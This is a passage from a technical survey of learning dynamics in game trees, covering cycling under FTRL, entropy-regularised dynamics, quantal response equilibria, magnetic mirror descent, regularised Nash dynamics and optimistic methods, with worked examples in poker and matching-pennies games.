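The theorem's main limitation is that few realistic game trees have a fully mixed equilibrium. Kuhn poker has none, because a player holding the King would sometimes face a bet and would have to be indifferent between calling, which wins two chips, and folding, which loses one. Any poker game with a hand that should always call or always fold lacks one for the same reason.

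Part of the proof still works. In any two-player zero-sum game, *J* never grows and can't fall below zero, so its total fall is finite. The rate of fall changes at a bounded speed, so that rate must go to zero. In the long run, each player's current strategy therefore earns the value of the game against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Mistakes that lose value against an equilibrium opponent, such as folding the King to a bet, die out.

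In one-move games, actions that no equilibrium uses die out. Because this holds from every starting point, it carries over to the counterfactual replicator dynamics on a tree, with plans in place of actions. In Kuhn poker, Player 2's only equilibrium strategy bluffs with the Jack only some of the time, so play should keep cycling among the remaining plans, according to Mertikopoulos and colleagues' analysis.

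Perolat and colleagues point out that play can approach a pure strategy despite volume preservation if the score gaps grow without limit. Suppose Player 1 can stop and win 1 from Player 2, or continue and let Player 2 decide whether Player 1 wins 2 or 0. Player 1 initially continues 10% of the time, and Player 2 initially picks 0 only 10% of the time. Continuing has the higher expected payoff at first, so its probability rises to 46%. But Player 2 learns to pick 0, and the probability of continuing then falls toward zero. The gap between Player 1's two scores grows without limit. The gap between Player 2's scores stays finite, and Player 2's probability of picking 0 settles at about 92%.

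This game has infinitely many equilibria, because Player 2 can pick 0 with any probability of at least one half. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give a single, pure equilibrium as the condition for convergence. That is too strict for game trees, because no player has a reason to switch between equilibria that differ only at unreached decisions.

### Finite steps and other learning rules

As in one-move games, finite steps can move play outwards. *J* is a convex function of the scores, and in a two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, its slope in the direction of the update is zero. So if both players run CFR with Hedge, update simultaneously and use the same step size everywhere, *J* never decreases, however small the steps are. In the coin game, one round with a step size of 0.5 lowers the second constant quantity from 0.04 to 0.038, so play has moved outwards. Falniowski and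 Mertikopoulos cite a result that FTRL with a constant step size is chaotic in one-move zero-sum games.

The published tests on game trees are consistent with this, although they mostly concern games that the theorem doesn't cover. Perolat and colleagues trained neural networks on Leduc poker with an added penalty and found that play could diverge when the penalty was small. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) uses sampled play to compare standard FTRL with two versions that change the payoffs. Both altered versions stabilised the current strategy and made it much less exploitable.

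*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) later extended recurrence to one-move games whose payoffs vary periodically. For game trees, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2025 that some versions of CFR with scale-invariant local learners have best-iterate convergence, meaning that by round *T*, at least one round's strategies have a NashConv of at most a constant divided by √*T*. Continuous-time FTRL cannot achieve this in a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium.

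Zhang and Stella try to avoid cycling without changing the payoffs. They use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older model from evolutionary game theory, and multiply it by the opponents' reach probability:

$$\dot\pi_i(a\mid I) = \rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\Big([A_i(I,a)]_+ - \pi_i(a\mid I)\sum_b [A_i(I,b)]_+\Big),$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. An action that does better than current play gains probability even if its probability is zero, and there are no accumulated scores, so the volume argument doesn't apply. In one-move zero-sum games, these dynamics converge to equilibrium. The proof uses half the sum of the squared positive advantages, which keeps falling until it reaches zero.

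Zhang and Stella state that the same holds on trees, with an exact formula for how fast the corresponding sum falls. The formula is wrong even for a player with no opponent. Consider the player who can stop and get 4, or continue and choose between 10 and 0, and who almost never continues but would take the 10 with probability 0.7. The best action at each decision then has an advantage of about 3, and the formula gives a rate of fall of 54. The actual rate is 27, because improving at the second decision makes continuing more attractive, which keeps up the advantage at the first. The proof also assumes that reach probabilities stay above a fixed positive level because they never become zero, but a probability can approach zero without reaching it. So the proof doesn't establish convergence on trees.

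The experiments are more encouraging. In Kuhn and Leduc poker with noisy payoffs, a neural-network version reduced NashConv quickly, and at first slightly faster than a replicator method with altered payoffs. When the bet size in Kuhn poker changed during training, the neural-network version kept NashConv lower, while the replicator method oscillated.

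## Regularised payoffs and decaying scores: convergence to a nearby equilibrium

The dynamics preserve volume because no score gap directly affects its own rate of change. Adding a small payoff bonus for actions that players rarely take breaks this condition. Score gaps then shrink by themselves, and in two-player zero-sum games the current strategies converge. However, they converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original one.

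### Why an entropy bonus makes old scores fade

One way to regularise a one-move game is to change the payoff of action *a* from $u_a$ to $u_a - \tau\log x_a$, where $x_a$ is the action's current probability and τ > 0 is the temperature. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the added term is a bonus. At temperature 1, the bonus is 0.69 for an action with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for an action with probability 0.01. The player's average bonus is τ times the entropy of their strategy.

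The scores now grow at the rate $\dot s_a = u_a - \tau\log x_a$. With softmax, $\log x_a = s_a - \log\sum_b e^{s_b}$, so

$$\dot s_a = u_a - \tau s_a + \tau\log\sum_b e^{s_b}.$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the strategy and we can drop it:

$$\dot s_a = u_a - \tau s_a, \qquad s_a(t) = e^{-\tau t}s_a(0) + \int_0^t e^{-\tau(t-r)}\,u_a(r)\,dr.$$

A player who earns the entropy bonus therefore behaves exactly like one who earns the original payoffs but forgets them at the rate τ. At temperature 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight every 6.9 units of time. The scores stop changing when $s_a = u_a/\tau$, which gives

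$$x_a = \frac{e^{u_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_b/\tau}}.$$

The rest point is the softmax of the payoffs divided by the temperature. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, wrote the same dynamics as an adjusted replicator equation,

$$\dot x_a = x_a\,(u_a - \bar u) - \tau\,x_a\Big(\log x_a - \sum_b x_b\log x_b\Big),$$

and proved the equivalence for many other penalties besides entropy. Others had found special cases earlier. For example, Karl Tuyls and colleagues reached a two-player version in 2003 by studying Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a moving average of each action's payoff.

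Adding an entropy bonus to the payoffs has an effect even though FTRL already includes an entropy penalty. FTRL subtracts its penalty once from the whole accumulated score, so the penalty matters less as the score grows. The bonus applies at every moment, so it accumulates along with the payoffs.

The decay also keeps the scores bounded. If payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, every score ends up between −*M*/τ and *M*/τ, so no action's probability can approach zero. Volume shrinks too, because the decay pulls each score gap toward zero at rate τ, so the recurrence proof no longer applies.

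Forgetting also removes the empty threat that survives under the counterfactual signal in the entry game. The incumbent's initial score gap between fighting and accommodating fades, and the payoffs only push it below zero. The incumbent eventually fights less than half the time at any temperature, so entering gives the entrant a higher payoff than staying out. At temperature 0.25, play settles with the entrant entering about 98% of the time and the incumbent fighting 2% of the time.

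### Quantal response equilibrium

In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy is the softmax of their payoffs against the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter and chose almost at random when the lights were similar. Players in such an equilibrium are more likely to make mistakes that lose little payoff than mistakes that lose a lot, and they have correct beliefs about each other's mistakes. As the softmax temperature goes to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

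The bonus can represent errors in judging payoffs rather than a real payment. If players always choose the action that looks best, but misjudge each payoff by an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, their choice probabilities are exactly the softmax above.

A positive temperature generally moves the rest point away from a mixed Nash equilibrium, because softmax gives equally good actions equal probability. Abdelraouf and colleagues proved, for a single population, that an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability is a rest point of the decaying scores only if it is uniform. In ordinary matching pennies the equilibrium is uniform, so the rest point stays at one half at every temperature.

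On a game tree, there are two natural ways to extend the definition. One is to list every plan and apply the softmax to whole plans. The other is the agent quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, defined on the agent form of the game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, write the agent condition as a softmax at each information set:

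$$\pi_i(a\mid I) = \frac{e^{Q_i^\pi(I,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_i^\pi(I,b)/\tau}}.$$

The values here are the averaged values, without a reach weight.

The two definitions can give different results even for a player with no opponent. Suppose a player can stop or continue. If the player continues, chance ends the game half the time, and otherwise the player chooses left or right. Every outcome pays 0. In the agent form, stopping and continuing have the same value, so the player stops half the time. In the plan form, there are three equally good plans (stop, continue and go left, continue and go right), so the player stops one third of the time.

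McKelvey and Palfrey treat this sensitivity to the shape of the tree as a prediction, and it matched some experiments on games that differ only in inessential ways. They also found that the agent form could explain why people keep passing in the centipede game, which researchers had previously attributed to altruism. In almost all games, the agent form selects a single sequential equilibrium, one whose choices are optimal even at decisions that play does not reach, given consistent beliefs about earlier play.

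### Matching pennies with a large prize

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the effect of the temperature with a biased matching pennies game. Player 1 wins 1 if both coins show heads, wins 10 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that Player 1 and Player 2 show heads. Player 1's expected payoff is 2*y* − 1 from heads and 10 − 11*y* from tails, and these are equal at *y* = 11/13 ≈ 0.846. The same calculation for Player 2 gives *x* = 11/13.

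At a positive temperature, the logarithm of each player's odds of heads must equal the payoff difference divided by τ:

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{13y-11}{\tau}, \qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y} = \frac{11-13x}{\tau}.$$

At temperature 1, the solution is *x* ≈ 0.675 and *y* ≈ 0.902. At these values, Player 1 earns about 0.805 from heads and 0.074 from tails, a difference of 0.73. The odds of heads should then be e^0.73, or about 2.08, which matches 0.675/0.325. Player 2 earns −0.35 from heads and −2.57 from tails, a difference of 2.22, which gives odds of about 9.2 and matches 0.902/0.098.

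| Temperature | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | NashConv in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.892 | 0.253 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 |

As the temperature falls, Player 1's probability first drops below one half, then rises towards 11/13. It drops at high temperatures because Player 2 still shows tails often and the prize of 10 attracts Player 1. At low temperatures, NashConv is roughly half the temperature.

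Convergence is slower at low temperatures. Let *J* be the distance from the recurrence proof, measured to the regularised equilibrium. In a one-move zero-sum game with the entropy bonus, a short calculation gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = -\tau\sum_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i,\pi_i) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\pi^*_i)\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first terms add up to *J* and the others can't be negative, so *J* falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. Near the equilibrium the two divergences are almost equal, and *J* falls about twice as fast. Players who start at fifty-fifty with temperature 1 have *J* = 0.436, and by time 5 it is below 0.003.

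The players still circle the equilibrium, but they spiral inwards. At temperature 1, a circle near the equilibrium takes about 3.5 units of time and shrinks the distance between the score gaps and their equilibrium values to 3% of what it was. At temperature 0.1, a circle takes about 3.7 units and shrinks the distance to 69% of what it was.

### Two payoff changes for game trees

On a tree, each player moves at several information sets, so the bonus at each one needs a weight. Perolat and colleagues proposed two ways to set the weights. Both compare play with a reference strategy μ that gives every action positive probability, such as the uniform strategy. When a player picks *a* at *I*, the player's payoff is reduced by an amount proportional to $\log(\pi_i(a\mid I)/\mu_i(a\mid I))$. This amount is negative, and therefore a bonus, for actions that the player uses less often than μ does.

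The reach-divided charge works in any monotone game. At each of player *i*'s own nodes, it changes player *i*'s payoff to

$$r_i(h,a) - \frac{\tau}{\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)}\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid I)}{\mu_i(a\mid I)}.$$

In the expected charge, the division cancels everyone else's part of the reach probability. A player's total charge then depends only on that player's own strategy, and adding such a term to the payoffs keeps the game monotone. If the players follow the replicator dynamics on counterfactual values, *J* satisfies

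$$J(t) \le J(0)\,e^{-\tau t}.$$

(The paper's theorem states the distance as a sum over nodes, while its proof uses a sum over information sets. The bound holds for the sum over sets.)

A variant in the paper's appendix divides by the reach probability of the whole information set instead of the node. The counterfactual weight cancels this division, so the scores at every information set decay at the same rate τ, as in a one-move game. If there is also no reference strategy, so that the penalty is just the logarithm of the action's probability, the rest point is the quantal response equilibrium over whole plans. This is because the entropy of a player's distribution over plans equals the sum of the entropies at the information sets, each weighted by the player's own reach probability, a result by Chun Kai Ling and colleagues that Sokota and colleagues use.

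The zero-sum charge is for two-player zero-sum games. Whoever moves pays $\tau\log(\pi_i(a\mid I)/\mu_i(a\mid I))$ to the opponent, without any division, so the players' payoffs still cancel. The scores at *I* now decay at the rate $\tau\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$, which is slow where the opponent and chance rarely allow play to arrive. Perolat and colleagues prove

$$J(t) \le J(0)\,e^{-\zeta\tau t},$$

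where ζ is the smallest value of $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ over all information sets and over all strategies with *J* no larger than at the start. Suppose the players in Kuhn poker start with probability one half on every action. Player 1 faces a bet after checking the Queen only if chance deals the Queen, with probability 1/3, and Player 2 bets, with probability 1/2. So ζ is at most 1/6. In a game where players hold two cards from a full deck, chance alone makes ζ at most 1/1,326.

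The guarantee covers the worst case, because it applies the slowest rate of decay to the whole tree. But ζ can't be zero, because *J* never rises above its starting value, which keeps every probability away from zero.

### Why dividing by the reach probability is hard with samples

A program that goes through the whole tree can easily compute the reach-divided charge, because it knows both players' strategies and multiplies each charge by the same reach probability it divided by.

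A player who learns from sampled hands doesn't know these probabilities, because the divisor $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)$ depends on the opponent's strategy and on cards the player can't see. Dividing by the reach of the whole information set avoids the dependence on hidden cards, but the player would still have to estimate how often the opponent lets play reach that set.

Even with a known divisor, the charges can be extremely large, like the importance weights in sampled CFR. If the other players reach a node with probability 0.001, the charge there is 1,000 times its size at a node they always reach, but it appears in at most one hand in 1,000. Its average is moderate, but the average of its square is also 1,000 times as large. Perolat and colleagues recommend the zero-sum charge for sampled play for this reason.

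Sokota and colleagues also point out that the players can't run Perolat and colleagues' version independently, and that its scores, which a network has to approximate, can grow without limit. At a lower temperature, the scores can grow larger before the decay balances the payoffs.

### A single equilibrium

Both results hold for every Nash equilibrium of the altered game, and the current strategies can't converge to two different points, so the altered game has only one Nash equilibrium. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) show that this uniqueness can also be useful outside learning, for planning during play.

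They consider games in which players publicly announce their strategies as they go. This removes the hidden information, so a program can solve the game backwards from the end. With ordinary payoffs, the resulting strategies can be very bad. In a rock-paper-scissors game where payoffs double if anyone plays scissors, the only equilibrium strategy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If Player 1 announces this strategy, every reply earns Player 2 the same amount, so always playing rock is a valid solution for Player 2 in the announced game, but it loses to paper in the original game.

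With a small entropy bonus, Player 2 has only one best reply. Sokota and colleagues prove that the solution of the announced game then matches the regularised equilibrium of the original game. A low enough temperature brings this solution as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium.

### How much NashConv a temperature leaves

In a one-move game, each player's regularised strategy maximises the expected payoff plus τ times the entropy. A player who switches to another strategy therefore can't gain more in expected payoff than τ times the entropy lost. The entropy of *n* actions lies between 0 and log *n*, so the gain is at most τ log *n*, and

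$$\mathrm{NashConv} \le 2\tau\log n$$

for two players with *n* actions each. Abdelraouf and colleagues use the same argument for a single population. In the biased matching pennies, the bound is 1.39 at temperature 1, and the actual figure is 0.455.

For the zero-sum charge on a tree, let $C_i(\pi)$ be player *i*'s expected total charge before the opponent's payments. Player *i*'s altered payoff is $V_i - C_i + C_j$, where *j* is the opponent. At the regularised equilibrium π, switching to $\pi_i'$ can't raise this payoff, so

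$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_j) - V_i(\pi) \le C_i(\pi_i',\pi_j) - C_i(\pi) + C_j(\pi) - C_j(\pi_i',\pi_j).$$

If we add the inequalities for the two players, the two middle terms cancel. The last term is never positive, because a player's expected charge is a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so we can drop it. This leaves each player's expected charge after switching, $C_i(\pi_i',\pi_j)$. With a uniform reference strategy, the expected charge for a move among at most *n* actions is at most τ log *n*. NashConv is therefore at most τ log *n* times the sum, over the players, of the most moves each can make in one play of the game.

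In Kuhn poker, Player 1 moves at most twice and Player 2 once, so NashConv is at most 3τ ln 2, or about 2.1τ. If the charge is instead divided by the reach of the whole information set, it counts every set that the player's own moves lead to, however unlikely the cards. Each player's own moves can lead to all six of their sets, so the bound rises to 12τ ln 2, or about 8.3τ.

This changes the comparison between the two rates of convergence, because the same temperature alters the game less under the zero-sum charge. To guarantee a NashConv of 0.01 in Kuhn poker, the reach-divided charge needs a temperature of 0.0012, and *J* then falls at a rate of at least 0.0012. The zero-sum charge can use a higher temperature, 0.0048, for the same guarantee. If ζ were 1/6, its guaranteed rate would be 0.0008, which is two-thirds of the reach-divided charge's rate, whereas at equal temperatures it would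 be one-sixth.

Perolat and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff with their neural networks for Leduc poker, which could diverge when the penalty was small. In their 2020 experiments, they lowered the temperature from 1 to various targets during training. The best result was a NashConv of 0.10 with a target of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that imitates the average strategy.

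Srinivasan and colleagues had earlier seen current strategies converge in Leduc poker, although their theory covered only average strategies. These results suggest that the entropy bonus in those runs, which had a weight of 0.1, may have caused the convergence.

### Magnetic mirror descent

The exponential rates above are for continuous time. With finite steps, Hedge moves outwards, so the decay has to be strong enough to overcome this. Sokota and colleagues analyze a discrete rule that they call magnetic mirror descent. In a one-move game, the player chooses

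$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\Big\{\sum_a x_a u_a(t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(x,\mu) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(x,x_t)\Big\}.$$

The first penalty draws the strategy towards a fixed reference strategy μ, the magnet. The second is the usual mirror descent penalty, which a smaller step size η makes stronger. The solution is

$$x_{t+1,a} \;\propto\; \Big(x_{t,a}\;\mu_a^{\,\eta\tau}\;e^{\eta u_a(t)}\Big)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

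With a uniform magnet, the player adds η times the payoff to each score, as in Hedge, and then divides all the scores by 1 + ητ. So magnetic mirror descent is score decay in discrete time. Sokota and colleagues show that it is also the same as ordinary mirror descent on the regularised payoffs with step size η/(1 + ητ).

Their theorem requires η ≤ τ/*L*², where *L* measures how strongly one player's payoffs react to changes in the other's strategy. If both players update at the same time with exact expected payoffs, then

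$$J_{t+1} \le \frac{J_t}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

Researchers call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the distance falls along a straight line. The condition on η is needed because the finite step causes outward drift. In each round, the decay shrinks the distance by a proportion of about ητ, while the finite step increases it by a proportion of order η², so the distance shrinks overall if η is small compared with τ.

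In the biased matching pennies, *L* is 5.5, because if Player 2 moves 0.01 of probability from heads to tails, the two probabilities change by 0.02 in total and Player 1's payoff for tails changes by 0.11. At temperature 1, the theorem allows a step size of 0.033, and *J* falls by at least 3.2% per round. Starting from fifty-fifty, *J* falls to 0.001 within about 190 rounds. At temperature 0.1, the largest allowed step is ten times smaller and the decay per unit of step is also ten times weaker, so the bound rises to about 19,000 rounds.

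So with the theorem's step sizes, reaching a NashConv of ε takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. This is about the same as the bound for the average strategy under Hedge, but here the current strategy converges without averaging. The theorem's step sizes are cautious, since near the equilibrium at temperature 1 the rule remains stable up to a step size of about 0.88.

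For game trees, the theorem covers only a version that works with whole strategies in sequence form. Each player receives the expected payoff credited to each of their sequences and uses dilated entropy, the same reach-weighted penalty to which kernelised Hedge corresponds. The update runs through the player's information sets from the bottom of the tree up, and the current strategies converge at a linear rate to the quantal response equilibrium over whole plans. Sokota and colleagues describe this as the first linear convergence result of its kind for a method that uses only expected payoffs.

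(The step size that they state for trees is too large for their proof. They rescale the penalty to meet the theorem's conditions, and the limit on η should then include the square of a constant that measures how strongly curved the penalty is. For Player 1 in Kuhn poker, this constant is at most 1/3, because there is a separate opening decision for each of three cards. A small enough step still works.)

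A simpler version applies the one-move rule at each information set to the action values $Q_i^\pi(I,a)$, without the counterfactual weight. If it converges with a uniform magnet, the limit is an agent quantal response equilibrium, but no theorem guarantees convergence. In experiments with exact values and a step size of τ/10, it converged in all four games that Sokota and colleagues tried: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-sided Liar's Dice, and a 2×2 version of Hex in which players can't see each other's stones.

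This version also approximated Nash equilibria well when the temperature fell over time or the magnet followed the current strategy. Its current strategies were competitive with CFR's average strategies, although CFR+ did best overall. The rule can be implemented with neural networks by making small changes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Sokota and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 3×3 Hex and tic-tac-toe, both with hidden moves. These games were too large for them to compute exact best responses, so they trained an opponent against each trained player for 10 million steps. The opponent won less against magnetic mirror descent than against neural fictitious self-play or PPO.

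## From a regularised equilibrium to an exact one without averaging

A fixed entropy bonus makes the current strategies converge, but to a point slightly away from the exact equilibrium, and lowering the temperature to reduce this error slows convergence. One way around this is to keep the bonus but move the point it pulls towards. The other is to leave the payoffs alone and change how players react to them.

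### Moving the reference strategy

Perolat and colleagues proposed learning in stages. In the first stage, a penalty applies to departures from the uniform strategy, and the players learn until they reach the regularised equilibrium. Each stage's equilibrium then becomes the reference strategy for the next stage. The temperature never has to fall. If a stage ends at its own reference strategy, the players are at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because any profitable deviation would have moved them away from it. The penalty for a small departure is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from a profitable deviation is proportional to the size itself, so for a small enough deviation the gain exceeds the penalty.

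The table shows the scheme at temperature 1 in the biased matching pennies game, where both players show heads with probability 0.846 at equilibrium. *J* is the distance to this equilibrium.

| Stage | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | *J* | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.159 |
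| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.329 |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.0006 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.0002 | 0.057 |

With a fixed reference, NashConv would stay at 0.455. Here *J* falls at every stage, by a factor of about 3.9 once play is near the equilibrium. NashConv can still rise from one stage to the next because the strategies circle the equilibrium as they approach it.

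The scores explain why this works. At the end of stage *k*, with strategies $\pi_k$, each action's score is

$$s_k = s_{k-1} + \frac{u(\pi_k)}{\tau}.$$

This is Hedge with step size 1/τ, except that it uses the payoffs against the new strategies instead of the old ones. Hedge moves outwards because each step follows the tangent at its starting point. A step that uses the new payoffs follows the tangent at its end point, so it starts outside the curve on which it ends. Near the equilibrium in this example, Hedge with step size 1 multiplies *J* by 3.9 per round, and the staged scheme at temperature 1 divides it by 3.9 per stage. A higher temperature makes the steps smaller, and at temperature 10 *J* falls by only about 3% per stage.

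In their neural-network experiments, Perolat and colleagues changed the reference every 75,000 learning steps and blended the old and new references over the first half of each period. In Leduc poker, this let learning converge even at very high temperatures, so the choice of temperature mattered less.

### The proof and the conjecture

Their proof starts from an equation for the change in *J* over a stage. In a two-player zero-sum game, it reduces to

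$$J_k = J_{k-1} - D(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1}) - \frac{L_k}{\tau},$$

where *D* is the same reach-weighted distance as in *J*, taken between the new and old strategies, and $L_k$ is the total that the players' new strategies would lose against equilibrium opponents. Neither term can be negative, so *J* never rises. Perolat and colleagues show that the result of a stage depends continuously on its reference, and that the distance to the nearest equilibrium falls strictly unless the reference is already one. The distance therefore goes to zero. (One step uses Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction, but the charge for a small deviation is still small enough for the argument to work.)

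The theorem requires every Nash equilibrium to be fully mixed. If a two-player zero-sum game has two fully mixed equilibria, every point on the line through them is also an equilibrium, all the way to the boundary, where some action has probability zero. So the theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that is fully mixed. It excludes Kuhn poker and even the coin game, where Player 1 can quit with any probability. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the scheme converges in the other cases too.

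For two-player zero-sum games, the conjecture is true if each stage ends exactly at its equilibrium, and the equation above is enough to prove it. The proof starts with one-move games. Every such game has an equilibrium in which each unused action does strictly worse than the used ones against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. When *J* is measured from that equilibrium, it never rises, so the probabilities of the used actions stay above some positive level. The losses $L_k$ have a finite sum over all stages, so the probability of each unused action does too, and therefore goes to zero. The changes between stages also go to zero.

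At any point that the strategies keep returning to, the used actions must all earn the value of the game, since otherwise their relative probabilities would keep changing. The distance measured from this point can rise only in proportion to the probability of the unused actions. These rises have a finite total, and the distance comes arbitrarily close to zero, so it must converge to zero. No unused action can earn more than the value of the game at this point, because its relative probability would then grow at every stage instead of vanishing. The point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

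The proof carries over to game trees if the penalty is divided by everyone else's probability of reaching the whole information set. Each stage is then the same as a stage over whole plans with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the starting strategy gives every plan positive probability. The proof doesn't cover monotone games with more players, and it doesn't give a convergence rate.

### Stratego, annealing and adaptive stages

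The staged scheme became known as regularised Nash dynamics. In 2022 a larger DeepMind team, again led by Julien Perolat, used it to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. DeepNash combined the zero-sum version of the charge with a neural network, sampled self-play and the NeuRD update. It used no search during play and reached the top three of the all-time ranking on Gravon, an online platform with expert human players. Nobody can compute NashConv in a game as large as Stratego, so these results show that the program was strong but not how close it came to equilibrium. The convergence theorem assumes exact payoffs and stages that run to completion, so it doesn't apply to DeepNash.

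A second approach, annealing, lowers the temperature instead of moving the reference. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that players can reach a NashConv of ε in about log(1/ε)/ε rounds by fixing a temperature proportional to ε. But the players have to choose ε in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final round. Cai and colleagues point out that players could meet the same standard trivially by running any low-regret algorithm for *T* − 1 rounds and then playing its average strategy in round *T*. A temperature that falls gradually gives a guarantee for every round, but the known bound shrinks only as *T*^(−1/4).

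*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* claimed that repeatedly lowering the temperature gives a much better rate for game trees, roughly 1/*T* for the current strategy. According to Cai and colleagues, the analysis has a gap, and the rate holds only for some rounds.

Other researchers have combined a moving reference with regret matching, which is usually faster than Hedge in practice. In 2023, Linjian Meng and colleagues used regret matching+ with a penalty on the squared distance from the reference. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, extended the analysis to other versions of regret matching. They prove that within *T* rounds of a stage, at least one strategy comes within a constant times 1/√*T* of the stage's target. They also prove that the targets converge to a Nash equilibrium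 of the original one-move game, without requiring that equilibrium to be fully mixed.

The second proof assumes that each stage ends exactly at its target. In practice, the strategies can oscillate around the target, and a stage of fixed length may stop when they are far from it and pass on a poor reference. Ren and colleagues therefore end a stage when exploitability has fallen enough, for example by half. They also double the penalty weight when exploitability is falling, halve it when progress stalls, and discount old regrets. They describe the result as linear convergence, but they show only that the error halves with each stage, without bounding how long a stage may take. Measuring exploitability also requires a best response, which takes too much computation in large games.

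On game trees, Meng and colleagues' penalty produced a complicated extra term at each information set, which they dropped without proving that the method still converged. Ren and colleagues instead add the penalty separately at each information set and don't pass it up to earlier decisions. They state that the current strategies converge, again without giving a rate. Their algorithm for games with trembles uses the same approach.

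### Optimism

Optimistic rules don't change the payoffs. The staged scheme needs the payoffs against strategies that the players haven't computed yet. An optimistic rule estimates these with the latest payoffs, so it counts the latest payoffs twice.

In the earlier matching pennies example, eight rounds of Hedge lowered *H* from 0.04 to about 0.015, away from its equilibrium value of 0.0625. With optimistic Hedge, *H* first falls to 0.028 because there is no earlier payoff to extrapolate from, then rises at every step to 0.053 after eight rounds.

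Chung-Wei Lee, Christian Kroer and Haipeng Luo proved in 2021 that the current strategies converge on game trees under several optimistic rules, exponentially fast for some of the rules. The learner receives the expected payoff credited to each sequence, and the penalty is either entropy or squared distance, in its plain or dilated form. With a dilated penalty, the program can update one information set at a time, from the bottom of the tree up.

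The results for entropy still assume a unique equilibrium, which Kuhn poker doesn't have. The guarantees also require small step sizes, which make learning slow. Ren and colleagues note that larger steps can make performance worse, as happened in Leduc poker.

### Rules that never forget

Optimistic Hedge can also be arbitrarily slow to approach equilibrium. Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is true of a broad class of rules that don't forget the past quickly, including optimistic versions of FTRL. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the current strategies are still far from equilibrium after that many rounds.

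A small game shows how this happens. Player 1 chooses A or B, and Player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1 pays Player 2 the following amounts:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Player 1 plays A 99.9% of the time, and Player 2 plays L just under half the time. Suppose both start at fifty-fifty and follow the replicator dynamics. R does much better than L against B, so Player 2 moves to R, and the probability of L falls to about 7%. Player 1 then moves to A until B has almost no probability. L now earns 0.001 more than R, so Player 2 moves slowly back toward L, taking about 2,600 units of time to reach fifty-fifty. At that point NashConv is about 0.001.

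But A has been the better action throughout, so its score is now almost 700 ahead. As Player 2 keeps moving towards L, B becomes better, but Player 1 can't switch until A's lead is gone. That takes another 2,600 units of time. Near the end of this period, Player 2 plays L about 93% of the time, and Player 1 could gain about 0.43 per round by switching to B. If we replace 0.501 with 0.500001, everything takes 1,000 times longer. Optimism makes almost no difference, because counting the latest payoff twice changes the score gap by at most about half a point.

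The staged scheme with an entropy penalty has the same weakness. Its scores are also running totals, so the number of stages it needs can be arbitrarily large even in games with two actions per player.

Optimistic gradient descent avoids the problem. After each step, it replaces the result with the nearest valid strategy and continues from there. Once A has probability 1, further good results for A change nothing, so Player 1 starts to switch as soon as B does better. In one-move zero-sum games, the method's current strategies after *T* steps have a NashConv of at most a constant times 1/√*T*, and Cai and colleagues report that this rate is the best possible for the method.

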